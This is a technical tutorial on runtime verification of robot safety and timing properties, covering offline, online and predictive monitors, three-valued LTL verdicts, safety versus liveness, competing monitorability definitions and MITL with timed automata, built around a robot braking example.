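# Offline and Predictive Runtime Verification of Safety and Timed Properties in Autonomous Systems

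## What a runtime monitor checks, and when

Runtime verification checks individual executions of a system against precisely stated rules. One program records what the system does, and another compares the record with a rule and gives an answer such as "satisfied" or "violated". In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues trace the field under that name to a workshop founded in 2001. Engineers use it to test and debug a system before it goes into service, and to keep it safe and reliable afterwards.

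One example will carry most of the vocabulary. A mobile robot shares a floor with people and has to obey a single rule: whenever a person is within 2 m, the robot must bring its speed below 0.3 m/s within 0.5 s. Suppose the robot's computer writes down, ten times a second, the distance to the nearest person and the robot's own speed. Each line is an event (here a pair of measurements, elsewhere perhaps a message or a button press), the time beside it is its timestamp, and the whole time-ordered record is a trace. An invented stretch of one might look like this:

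| Time (s) | Distance to nearest person (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 12.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 12.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 12.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 12.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 12.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 12.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

A property is a rule stated precisely enough that a trace either satisfies or violates it. In this trace, the person first comes within 2 m of the robot at 12.3 s, so the robot must slow to 0.2 m/s by 12.8 s. At 12.8 s it is still moving at 0.4 m/s, and it doesn't reach 0.2 m/s until 12.9 s. The program that checks the trace against the property is the monitor, and its result, "violated", is the verdict.

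*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The trace is finite because a monitor has only the part of the run recorded so far, even if the run has no fixed end. That part does not always show whether a property holds. If the trace above had stopped at 12.5 s, the correct verdict on those lines alone would have been "inconclusive".

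A verdict also applies only to the trace. If the robot's camera misses a person, the log shows an empty floor, and the monitor reports "satisfied" while the robot drives into that person. Even with good sensors, getting a usable trace takes work. In ROS 2, the current generation of a widely used software platform for robots, a command such as "drive to this spot" looks like one operation to the programmer but uses five communication channels. For *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) had to write code that matches the messages on those channels by the command's identifier before a monitor could check any rule about the command as a whole.

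### How this differs from model checking and testing

Model checking is the best-known way of verifying a system before it runs. An engineer builds a model of the system, typically a set of states and the permitted steps between them, and a program explores every execution the model allows. The program either confirms that all of them satisfy the property or returns a counterexample, which is a trace that violates it.

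Let *L*(φ) be the set of all traces that satisfy a property φ, and *L*(*M*) the set of all traces that a model *M* can produce. Model checking determines whether *L*(*M*) ⊆ *L*(φ), while runtime verification determines whether *w* ∈ *L*(φ) for one observed trace *w*. Checking one trace usually takes far less computation. For nondeterministic finite automata (simple state machines that may have several possible next states), Leucker and Schallhart give the inclusion problem as PSPACE-complete and the membership problem as NLOGSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm for inclusion stays fast in the worst case as the automata grow, while membership remains easy to check. In model checking, this difficulty is known as "state explosion" because each added component multiplies the number of states to explore, and a model of a robot among moving people has many components.

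Runtime verification also needs no model of the system. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that it therefore works on black boxes, systems whose internals nobody can inspect. It checks the actual system, whereas model checking proves properties of a model, and the real robot may behave slightly differently from that model.

Runtime verification covers only the executions it observes. One trace satisfying a property doesn't show that the next one will, and the result is hard to generalize. Model checkers can settle questions about infinite executions with a finite exploration, because a system with finitely many states must eventually return to a state it has visited and can then repeat the same loop forever. Bauer and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails on logs, which record only a few variables. Two log entries with the same distance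 and speed may come from situations with different battery levels, different plans or a person walking the other way, so they don't show that the robot could repeat what it did in between.

Testing is closer to runtime monitoring, since it also examines a limited number of executions, but a tester chooses the inputs. To test the robot's rule, somebody would walk towards the robot at various speeds and from various angles. A monitor checks only the executions that happen to occur, and AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, an entry in a catalogue of verification methods, leaves input generation and coverage to other techniques. If nobody comes within 2 m of the robot all day, the trace satisfies the rule but provides no information about the brakes. Logicians call such a result vacuous, and *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring tool of the same name that includes a separate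 measure to detect it.

Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing, and as "testing forever" when the monitor stays in the finished product. The second description is the better argument for runtime verification, because a situation that nobody thought to test may come up a year after testing ends, and a monitor that is still running will at least observe it.

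Runtime verification matters for robots because their safety is hard to establish in advance. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers that apply mathematically rigorous methods to autonomous robots. Of these, 130 used model checking and 24 used runtime verification, though the number on runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013. They also warn that a changing environment makes it hard for any model to capture all the interactions and uncertainties a robot will meet. Robots also increasingly choose their movements with neural networks, which makes verification harder. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note that these networks are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and are vulnerable to adversarial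 inputs. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that establishing the safety of such systems in advance is very costly, "if not impossible".

Proofs done before deployment are still useful. A proof about a robot nearly always assumes something about its surroundings, such as that people walk no faster than a certain speed, and a monitor can check that assumption in the field. Leucker and Schallhart recommend combining proofs and monitors in this way.

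### Always, eventually, until

Software can generate a monitor automatically, provided somebody writes the property in a formal language. Most of the languages in this report descend from linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. LTL starts from plain statements that are true or false at each position of a trace. For the robot, let *near* stand for "a person is within 2 m" and *slow* for "the speed is below 0.3 m/s". Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the logic has operators that reach along the trace:

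- "Always φ", written G φ or □φ, holds at a position if φ is true there and at every later position.
- "Eventually φ", written F φ or ◇φ, holds if φ is true there or at some later position.
- "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds if ψ is true there or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. In the notation of Bauer and colleagues, where *w*, *i* ⊨ φ means that φ holds at position *i* of trace *w*:

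*w*, *i* ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a *k* ≥ *i* with *w*, *k* ⊨ ψ, and *w*, *l* ⊨ φ for every *l* with *i* ≤ *l* < *k*.

"Eventually φ", written F φ, is true U φ, because nothing has to hold until φ does. "Always φ" is ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ does not fail at the current position or any later one.

The rule "the robot does not move until it has worked out where it is" can be written as ¬*moving* U *localised*. This formula also requires the robot to work out its location eventually, so a robot that stays in its dock forever and never does so violates it. The "weak until" operator drops that requirement. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) presents it alongside operators that refer to the past, such as P ("sometime in the past"). With P, the weak version of the rule becomes G(*moving* → P *localised*), meaning that whenever the robot moves, it has already localised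 itself. Past conditions are convenient for a monitor because it can decide whether they hold at the current moment from the events recorded so far.

Without its deadline, the braking rule is G(*near* → F *slow*). The trace in the table does not violate this formula, because every position at which a person is near comes before the slow position at 12.9 s. The robot still missed its deadline, and it could have slowed down an hour later without violating the formula. LTL formulas describe the order of positions but not the time between them, so a rule with a deadline needs operators with time windows.

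### When the check runs, and which futures it covers

An offline monitor runs on a recording, and an online monitor runs while the system is still producing events. A monitor is predictive if it uses knowledge of the system to judge how the execution can continue. This is separate from when the monitor runs, although the three terms are often presented as alternatives. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network on runtime verification, uses the term *stage* for when a monitor runs, and its taxonomy lists stage separately from the monitor's other features.

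In offline checking, the monitor receives the trace after the system has stopped or after enough events have accumulated. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) warns against confusing this with asynchronous online monitoring, in which the monitor follows a live system without making it wait. For example, a monitor that runs two seconds behind a moving robot is still online.

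The same software can often do both offline and online checking. The framework that Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended has a logging mode, which stores events for later analysis, and a filtering mode, which sends each event to a checking program and holds the message back until the verdict arrives. They tried the filtering mode on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. The monitor let the robot drive only while the arm was in a safe position, and rejected commands to move the arm while the robot was driving. An offline check of the same rule could have detected that the robot had driven with its arm out, but only afterwards, too late to prevent a collision.

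An online monitor can intervene, but it has to process events as fast as they arrive. If it falls behind, the backlog can exhaust the memory, according to *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024). The monitor may also slow the system down. With the workload fixed, Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured a delay that grew roughly in proportion to the number of orders. An offline monitor has neither problem, and it can read the trace in any direction. Leucker and Schallhart advise against backward searches online because, in the worst case, the monitor would have to store everything that has happened.

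Without any knowledge of the robot, an online monitor can report the violation in the table at 12.8 s at the earliest. A predictive monitor can report it earlier if it uses the fact that this robot cannot brake harder than 2 m/s². At 12.5 s the robot can still meet the requirement, because full braking for the remaining 0.3 s would reduce its speed from 0.8 to 0.2 m/s. By 12.6 s it no longer can, because full braking for the remaining 0.2 s would only reduce its speed to 0.4 m/s. The monitor can therefore report the violation at 12.6 s, 0.2 s before the deadline passes.

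The early answer depends on the assumed braking rate. If the brakes can manage 3 m/s², the robot could still have braked in time at 12.6 s, and the alarm is false. If a wet floor allows only 1.5 m/s², it was already too late to brake at 12.5 s, and the alarm comes late. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) state that their predictive verdicts likewise depend on a model. Their example is a rover that patrols a simulated nuclear waste store and must turn back and abort its mission when it reads high radiation. After such a reading, but before the rover aborts, their monitor can already report that the mission will not be completed, because every continuation the model permits ends in an abort.

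A monitor can also use forecasts to filter a controller's options without issuing a verdict on the system. Ulus assumes a controller that proposes several possible trajectories at each moment. The monitor uses the recorded history to determine which requirements currently apply and rejects the trajectories that would violate them. The controller then chooses from the rest.

| | Offline | Online, without prediction | Online, with prediction |
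|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | The recorded trace, up to its end | The trace up to now | The trace up to now, plus a model of the system or data about it |
| Question | Did this run obey the rule? | Has this run already broken the rule? | Is this run going to break the rule? |
| Sources of error | Wrong or missing log entries; a badly stated rule | The same, plus events that arrive late or not at all | The same, plus false alarms and missed violations when the model or data are wrong |
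| Use of the answer | Debugging, accident analysis, judging test runs | Raising an alarm, blocking a command, stopping the robot | Braking early, replanning, choosing a safer action |

The last column describes the usual arrangement, but a predictive monitor can also run on old logs. As *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) observes, a tool that works online can also work offline, while the reverse is not always true. To replay a log, an engineer feeds the monitor one event at a time, hides later events from it, and notes when each warning comes. The later events then show whether the warning was right. On the trace above, the warning at 12.6 s would count as correct, with 0.2 s to spare. Repeating this over a few thousand hours of logs gives rates of false and missed alarms without putting anyone at risk. The logs should come from runs in which nothing acted on the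 warnings, because if a robot brakes in time after a correct warning, the warning looks false in the resulting trace.

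## What a finite observation can settle

Whether a finite trace settles a property depends on how the execution might continue, so the exact definitions treat a trace as the beginning of a complete execution. By convention, a complete execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a program that stops is modeled as repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of all infinite sequences that obey a given rule.

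### Safety and liveness

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property in 1977. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. Exact definitions of both appear in *Defining Liveness* by Alpern and Schneider (1985). Write σ for an infinite execution, σᵢ for its first *i* states, and αβ for a finite trace α followed by an infinite continuation β. Then:

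- *P* is a safety property if and only if, for every σ ∉ *P*, there is an *i* ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every β.
- *P* is a liveness property if and only if, for every finite trace α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

A finite trace is a bad prefix of a property *P* if every continuation of it violates *P*. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, whereas a liveness property has no bad prefixes. "Safety" is a technical term here, so "the robot never sounds its horn twice in a row" is a safety property even though nobody gets hurt if it fails. A rule that protects people may be a liveness property.

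No finite trace can show that a robot has violated the rule "the robot eventually slows", because the robot could still slow down on the next line of the trace. The rule is therefore a liveness property. It is not a safety property, because a robot that drives at 0.8 m/s forever violates it without producing a bad prefix. The same reasoning applies to the braking rule without its deadline, G(*near* → F *slow*).

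"The robot slows within 0.5 s" is a safety property if time grows without bound. In the braking example, where the person comes near at 12.3 s, the trace up to 12.8 s is a bad prefix. Without the condition on time, events could occur at 12.3 s, 12.55 s, 12.675 s and so on, each gap half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many fit in before 12.8 s. If the robot is fast at all of them, the execution violates the rule. But after any finite number of these events the robot could still meet the deadline, so this violation has no bad prefix. Work on timed systems usually rules out such executions by requiring time to grow without bound. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) note this in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* and adopt the requirement for their own results on monitoring. A robot that logs a line every tenth of a second meets the requirement automatically.

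Some properties are neither safety nor liveness. Any finite trace in which the robot moves before it has localised is a bad prefix for the rule ¬*moving* U *localised*. But if the robot violates the rule only by never localising, no finite trace can prove the violation. Alpern and Schneider split an "until" property into a safety part (here, the robot doesn't move before it has localised) and a liveness part (it eventually localises), and prove that every property can be split this way.

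Their proof uses topology, with safety properties as the closed sets and liveness properties as the dense sets, but the argument also works with prefixes alone. Let *S* contain every execution that does not begin with a bad prefix of *P*. This is the smallest safety property that includes *P*. Let *L* contain all of *P* plus every execution outside *S*. An execution in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite trace α has a continuation in *L*. If α has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. Otherwise α is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

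This split limits what a monitor can report. *P* and *S* have the same bad prefixes, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when *P* is certain to fail is in effect monitoring *S*, and the liveness part never causes an alarm. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), a follow-up by the same two authors, shows how to obtain both parts from the structure of a Büchi automaton, which is also the starting point for the monitors below.

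### Three verdicts

A monitor can confirm a property as well as refute it. It can do so once it observes a good prefix, which is a finite trace whose every continuation satisfies the property. For example, once the robot has localised without having moved, ¬*moving* U *localised* holds whatever the robot does next. A property is a co-safety property if every execution that satisfies it has a good prefix. "The robot eventually slows" is also a co-safety property, because one line of the trace with a low speed confirms it.

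Bauer and colleagues base their verdicts on these two kinds of prefix. For a finite trace *u* and an LTL formula φ, the verdict is

- satisfied, if *u*σ ⊨ φ for every infinite continuation σ (*u* is a good prefix);
- violated, if *u*σ ⊭ φ for every infinite continuation σ (*u* is a bad prefix);
- inconclusive otherwise.

LTL with this reading of finite traces is called LTL₃. It has the same formulas as ordinary LTL, and they mean the same thing on infinite traces. The two verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" would not be enough. While the robot is in its dock and has not localised, "satisfied" would be premature, because the robot might drive off on the next line of the trace, and "violated" would be a false alarm.

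One consequence is that the verdicts on the parts of a compound formula do not determine the verdict on the whole, so a correct monitor has to consider the entire formula. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives a short example. Before the first event, *p* and ¬*p* are both inconclusive, but *p* ∨ ¬*p* is already satisfied because it holds on every trace.

### From a formula to a monitor

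The construction in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* turns any LTL formula φ into a finite-state machine that gives one of the three verdicts after each event. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace so far satisfies φ, "satisfied" if no continuation satisfies ¬φ, and "inconclusive" if some continuations satisfy φ and others satisfy ¬φ.

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into two Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. It may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if some way of reading it passes through accepting states infinitely often.
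2. For every state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any trace at all if it started there. This emptiness check amounts to looking for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state, and it takes time proportional to the size of the automaton.
3. Discard the states that fail. After reading *u*, the automaton for φ can be in one of the remaining states exactly when some continuation of *u* satisfies φ. The same goes for ¬φ.
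4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. The standard method treats each set of states that the old automaton could be in as a single state of the new one.
5. Combine the two into one machine, attach a verdict to each combined state, and merge states that behave alike.

For ¬*moving* U *localised*, the automaton for φ needs two states, *waiting* and *done*. It can stay in *waiting* as long as the robot stands still, it can go from *waiting* to *done* on any event at which the robot has localised, and it never leaves *done*, which is its accepting state. The automaton for ¬φ has the states *unlocalised* and *broken*. It can stay in *unlocalised* until the robot localises, it can go to *broken* if the robot moves without having localised, and it never leaves *broken*. Both of its states are accepting, because a robot that never localises violates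 φ as well. All four states pass the emptiness check. On a short trace the sets of possible states develop like this:

| Event | Possible states for φ | Possible states for ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | waiting | unlocalised | inconclusive |
| standing still, not localised | waiting | unlocalised | inconclusive |
| standing still, localised | waiting, done | none | satisfied |
| moving, localised | done | none | satisfied |

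If the robot had driven off at the second event without localising, the automaton for φ would have had no transition to take, because it can stay in *waiting* only if the robot stands still and can enter *done* only if the robot has localised. The verdict would have been "violated". In either case the monitor can stop, because no later event will change the verdict. The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict. Bauer and colleagues derive the same monitor for a C++ programming rule that a program must not start a thread (a parallel strand of work) before it has finished initialising.

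Translating a formula into Büchi automata can increase the size exponentially, and so can making the automata deterministic. In the worst case, the number of states in the monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no other construction of a single deterministic monitor can avoid this. Bauer and colleagues tested their method on 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of specifications that engineers had written for real systems. For 54 of them, the monitor could reach a conclusive verdict, and each of those monitors had about as many states as the formula had symbols, and fewer than the two Büchi automata it came from. They attribute the small sizes to the formulas rather than to their method, so an unusual rule may still produce a huge monitor. A monitor can also skip step 4 and keep track of the sets of possible states while it runs, as in the table. This avoids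 one of the two exponential increases but takes more work per event.

### Never too early, never too late

The three verdicts are based on two requirements, which Bauer and colleagues state in their 2008 paper. *Impartiality* means that a monitor must not report "satisfied" or "violated" while some continuation would still lead to a different outcome. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues describe this as never revoking a conclusive verdict. *Anticipation* requires the monitor to give a conclusive verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same outcome.

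A monitor can easily meet one requirement without the other. One that always reports "inconclusive" is impartial but never detects a satisfaction or violation. One that reports "satisfied" until a bad prefix occurs meets the anticipation requirement, but must then retract its verdict. Together, the two requirements determine when a monitor must report "satisfied" or "violated", and LTL₃ gives exactly those verdicts.

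An anticipating monitor must report "violated" on the empty trace, before anything has happened, if no execution can satisfy the formula. It therefore has to solve the satisfiability problem for its language. Dong, Leucker and Schallhart conclude in *Impartial Anticipation in Runtime-Verification* that such monitors exist only for logics, such as LTL, in which an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

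A monitor can sometimes report a violation before it appears in the trace. Suppose the robot has two more rules that use the LTL operator X ("next"). X φ means that φ is true at the next position, and each position is one line of the log.

- After someone presses the stop button, the robot stands still for the next two lines: G(*stop* → (X ¬*moving* ∧ X X ¬*moving*)).
- After a call, the robot moves on at least one of the next two lines: G(*call* → (X *moving* ∨ X X *moving*)).

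If a call arrives on the same line as a press of the button, no continuation can satisfy both rules. A monitor for the two rules joined by "and" reports "violated" on that line, although the robot has not yet broken either rule. The robot breaks a rule one line later if it moves, and two lines later if it stands still. The monitor can report the violation early because the emptiness check has already removed every state from which the automaton would have to satisfy both conflicting requirements. Separate monitors for each rule would both still report "inconclusive" on that line.

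Not all monitoring algorithms anticipate. Some wait for an informative prefix, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi's term for a prefix that shows why the formula fails when the monitor evaluates it piece by piece. Bauer and colleagues compare the two approaches on G(*p* ∨ X false), which is equivalent to G *p* because "false" cannot hold at any position. When *p* fails, an LTL₃ monitor reports the violation at once, while a monitor that looks for informative prefixes needs one more event. On G(*p* ∨ F false), which also means G *p*, the monitor that looks for informative prefixes never reports anything. Nobody would write these formulas on purpose, but a large specification with many interacting rules can contain something equivalent. Bauer and colleagues concede that a user may find it harder to understand why an early alarm is right.

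The stop button example needs only the two rules and no knowledge of the robot, whereas the warning at 12.6 s in the braking example depended on a limit of 2 m/s² for the brakes. An LTL₃ monitor treats a drop from 0.8 to 0.2 m/s within a single line as a possible continuation, so the verdict must stay "inconclusive" until the deadline. Excluding such continuations requires an assumption about the system, which prediction from a model provides.

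### When no verdict ever comes

For some properties, the monitor's verdict is always "inconclusive". The standard example is "every request is eventually granted", G(*request* → F *granted*). Any finite trace can continue with grants forever, which satisfies the property, or with a request that is never granted, which violates it. The braking rule without its deadline has the same form, so its verdict is also always inconclusive.

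Such properties are common. For 43 of the 97 formulas in their collection, Bauer and colleagues obtained a monitor with a single state that answers "inconclusive" forever. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the number as 44.)

In their 2008 paper, Bauer and colleagues call this outcome "quite ugly" and split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor chooses between them by evaluating the formula as if the trace ended at the current event. Whatever must "eventually" happen must have happened by then, and whatever must "always" hold need only have held so far. (A checker of recorded logs has to make a similar choice when the log ends.) For G(*near* → F *slow*) on the braking trace, the verdict is "presumably true" at 12.2 s, when nobody is near, "presumably false" from 12.3 to 12.8 s, and "presumably true" again at 12.9 s. Despite the word "presumably",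 the method doesn't estimate likelihood. The verdict only records whether the robot still has to slow down in response to someone being near. This is useful to show on an operator's screen, but a controller shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

Mascle and colleagues use robust LTL, in which "always *p*" has four readings of decreasing strictness: *p* holds at every position, at all but finitely many, at infinitely many, or at least once. The monitor gives a three-valued verdict on each reading. If a drone must always fly stably and wobbles at take-off, an LTL₃ monitor reports "violated" and gives no further information. The robust monitor reports that the strictest reading has failed and later adds that the drone has been stable at least once.

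Under this scheme, every formula in the collection of Bauer and colleagues becomes monitorable, but the gain is limited. For "always stable", no finite trace can settle the two middle readings. For "every request is eventually granted", the weakest reading holds if there is at least one position where any request made is eventually granted, so a single event without a request satisfies it.

### Competing definitions of monitorability

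Before building a monitor, an engineer will want to know whether it can ever give an answer. *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* describes monitorability as the ability to give positive or negative verdicts early, from a prefix of the execution. Researchers disagree on how much of this ability a property needs before it counts as monitorable. Three definitions are in use:

- *Weak monitorability*: at least one finite trace gets a conclusive verdict.
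- *Strong monitorability*: every finite trace has some finite extension that gets a conclusive verdict. Bauer and colleagues use this definition and call a trace without any such extension an "ugly prefix".
- *Monitorability by a complete monitor*: there is a monitor that never gives a wrong verdict and detects every violation, or one that never gives a wrong verdict and detects every satisfaction. Amara and colleagues use this definition. For untimed properties it comes down to safety in the case of violations and to co-safety in the case of satisfactions.

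The names "weak" and "strong" follow Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, who extend both notions to rules with deadlines.

The property "*a* holds first, and *b* holds infinitely often", *a* ∧ G F *b*, shows how the definitions differ. Let *a* stand for "the robot is in its dock" and *b* for "the robot is charging". If the first event shows the robot outside its dock, the property is violated and the monitor can report it immediately. If the robot starts in its dock, no later observation can settle whether the property holds, because the robot could always go on to charge infinitely often or never charge again. The property is weakly monitorable because the monitor can reach a verdict in the first case. It is not strongly monitorable because every prefix that begins in the dock is ugly. It also has no complete monitor, because a robot that starts in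 its dock and eventually stops charging for good violates the property without producing a bad prefix.

| Property | Weak | Strong | Detects every violation | Detects every satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬*collision* | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ¬*moving* U *localised* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| G ¬*collision* ∧ F *delivered* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *docked* ∧ G F *charging* | yes | no | no | no |
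| G(*request* → F *granted*) | no | no | no | no |

Weak monitorability is useful for screening specifications. If a property fails this test, its monitor can never reach a verdict and only wastes computing time. A property that passes may still not be worth monitoring, since the verdict may depend on an event that hardly ever occurs.

Strong monitorability guarantees that a running monitor can always still reach a verdict. Without this guarantee, as Grosen and colleagues point out, users who see "inconclusive" can't tell whether a verdict may still come. The construction of Bauer and colleagues offers a remedy. All ugly prefixes, those after which no verdict is possible, lead to one state of the finished machine, so the monitor could report when it enters that state. But strong monitorability can be a weak guarantee. "No collision ever, and eventually a delivery" is strongly monitorable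 only because a collision always remains possible. If the robot never collides and never delivers, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

If a complete monitor for violations never raises an alarm during an infinite run, the run satisfied the property. For a rule that protects people, "monitorable" should mean that such a monitor exists. Amara and colleagues count ¬*moving* U *localised* as monitorable because a monitor can detect every satisfaction, but no monitor can detect the violation when a robot stays still and never localises.

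Definitions of monitorability vary between papers and sometimes within one, so readers have to check which is in use. In their abstract, Mascle and colleagues call a formula non-monitorable if every prefix leaves it undetermined, which is the failure of weak monitorability. In their introduction, they call a formula monitorable if every infinite trace has a finite prefix that decides it. By that definition, even "no collision ever" would fail, since a run without collisions never gets a verdict. Each of the 97 formulas, however, passed both the weak and strong tests or neither, because Bauer and colleagues found no ugly prefixes in any of the properties whose monitors could reach a verdict.

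The simplest way to make violations of "every request is eventually granted" detectable is to add a deadline. Amara and colleagues contrast the original with "every request is eventually followed by a grant within 5 time units". Once more than 5 time units pass after a request without a grant, the trace is a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect every violation. However, the new rule is stricter, since a grant after 5.1 time units now counts as a violation. Someone therefore has to decide what the limit should be.

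## How deadlines and measured signals get an exact meaning

A limit such as "within 0.5 s" doesn't specify whether a robot that slows at exactly 0.5 s is on time or late. It also doesn't specify when a lack of log entries after a person comes near counts as a violation. Timed logics define such cases, but not all in the same way.

### Timed words and MITL

In mathematical terms, a trace of events is a timed word. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, define it as a sequence of pairs (σ₁, τ₁), (σ₂, τ₂), … Each σᵢ is a letter from a finite alphabet and stands for what happened. Each τᵢ is a real number that gives the time, and it is never smaller than the one before. Three letters are enough for the braking rule:

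- *hazard*: a person is within 2 m and the robot moves at 0.3 m/s or more.
- *slow*: the robot moves at less than 0.3 m/s, wherever people are.
- *clear*: nobody is within 2 m and the robot moves at 0.3 m/s or more.

The braking trace becomes (*clear*, 12.2), (*hazard*, 12.3), (*hazard*, 12.4) and so on up to (*hazard*, 12.8), and then (*slow*, 12.9).

Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL) adds a time window *I* to the operators of LTL. For a timed word ρ:

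ρ, *i* ⊨ φ U_*I* ψ if and only if there is a *k* ≥ *i* with ρ, *k* ⊨ ψ and τₖ − τᵢ ∈ *I*, and ρ, *j* ⊨ φ for every *j* with *i* ≤ *j* < *k*.

The only new condition is τₖ − τᵢ ∈ *I*, which requires the second event to fall inside the window, counted from the first. As in LTL, F_*I* φ ("eventually, within *I*") is true U_*I* φ, and G_*I* φ ("always, throughout *I*") is ¬F_*I* ¬φ. The braking rule is then

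G(*hazard* → F_[0,0.5] *slow*).

The rule fails for the event at 12.3 s because its window ends at 12.8 s and contains only hazards. It holds for the event at 12.4 s because that window reaches 12.9 s, when the robot is slow. Since "always" requires the rule to hold for every event, the failure at 12.3 s is enough to violate it.

A bounded "always" expresses a minimum waiting time. In their 2025 paper on monitorability, Grosen and colleagues use the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. Its control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. One half of that rule is G(*xray* → G_[0,8) ¬*electron*), and the other half swaps the two modes. They suggest that monitoring the rule might have saved lives, although the monitor would also have needed a way to block the beam.

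The endpoints of an MITL window must be whole numbers or infinity, so a tool would measure the braking rule in tenths of a second and write [0,5]. A window must also contain more than one point, which excludes "exactly 0.5 s later". The more general Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) allows single-point windows, but Amara and colleagues recall that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary MTL formula is satisfiable, so none can build an anticipating monitor for every MTL formula. MITL avoids this problem because every MITL formula translates into an automaton on which an algorithm can run the necessary check.

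Writing the rule down exactly also reveals a gap in it. Suppose a person stands next to the robot for a minute while the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, dropping below 0.3 m/s for one log line every half second. Every *hazard* has a *slow* event within 0.5 s, so the robot satisfies the formula. The rule's author probably meant the stricter requirement that the robot is slow whenever a person has been within 2 m for the whole of the last 0.5 s. Expressing that requires an operator that refers to the past. The simpler formula is the standard pattern in work on timed monitoring, and the examples below use it.

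### Small differences between definitions

The same formula can have different meanings in different papers. Amara and colleagues use a *strict* "until", in which the second event must come after the current one. Suppose the robot is already slow when a person comes near, the person steps back at once, and the robot then drives fast for the next second. The formula *near* → F_[0,0.5] *slow* holds under the definition above, because the current event lies in the window, but fails under the strict definition, because no later event in the window is slow.

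The start of the window can also differ. *Monitoring Timed Properties (Revisited)* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the work on efficient monitoring, has a clause for "until" that counts time from the event *before* the current one. Read literally, this clause would make the braking window run from 12.2 s to 12.7 s. The extended version counts from the current event.

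Laws of LTL can also fail once time windows are added. In LTL, "φ until ψ" fails either because ψ never happens or because φ stops holding before ψ has happened. Amara and colleagues carried this law over to MTL in an earlier paper, but they now show with a counterexample that it is wrong there. The rule *docked* U_[1,2] *localised* fails for a robot that is neither docked nor localised at 0 s and localises at 1 s, because the robot was not docked at the start. The first explanation doesn't apply, since the robot localised inside the window. The second, with the same window attached, requires an event between 1 s and 2 s at which the robot is neither docked nor localised, with no localisation before it. The trace has no such event; the robot broke the "docked" condition before the window opened. A tool that simplifies formulas with the old law would give wrong verdicts on such traces.

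The largest difference is between event-based and continuous-time readings. Everything so far has used the event-based reading, also called "pointwise", in which a formula is true or false only at events. The original definition of MITL used continuous time, in which conditions hold or fail at every instant. Suppose a robot logs only changes. It records *slow* at 11.0 s, *near* at 12.3 s, and nothing else until the person leaves at 14.0 s, and it drives slowly the whole time. On the continuous reading, *slow* still holds at 12.3 s, so the robot obeys *near* → F_[0,0.5] *slow*. On the event-based reading, the robot violates the rule because no *slow* event occurs between 12.3 s and 12.8 s.

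Even the trivial formula F_[1,2] true can change its truth value between the continuous and event-based readings. It holds on every continuous execution, because time always passes through the window, but on the event-based reading it holds only if some event occurs between one and two seconds from now. The event-based version also adds the operator X ("next"), which the original lacked because continuous time has no next instant. Logging the full state at a fixed rate, as the robot in the braking example does, removes the most obvious disagreements between the readings, but not those about what happens between two log lines.

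### An automaton for the half-second rule

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks, all of which advance at the same rate. A transition may have a *guard*, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the transition, and it may *reset* some clocks to zero. The automaton for the braking rule has one clock, *x*, and three locations:

- In *free*, where it starts, it stays on *slow* and *clear*. On *hazard* it moves to *counting* and resets *x*.
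- In *counting*, it stays on *hazard* and *clear* if *x* ≤ 0.5, and returns to *free* on *slow* if *x* ≤ 0.5. On any event with *x* > 0.5 it moves to *late*.
- In *late*, it stays forever.

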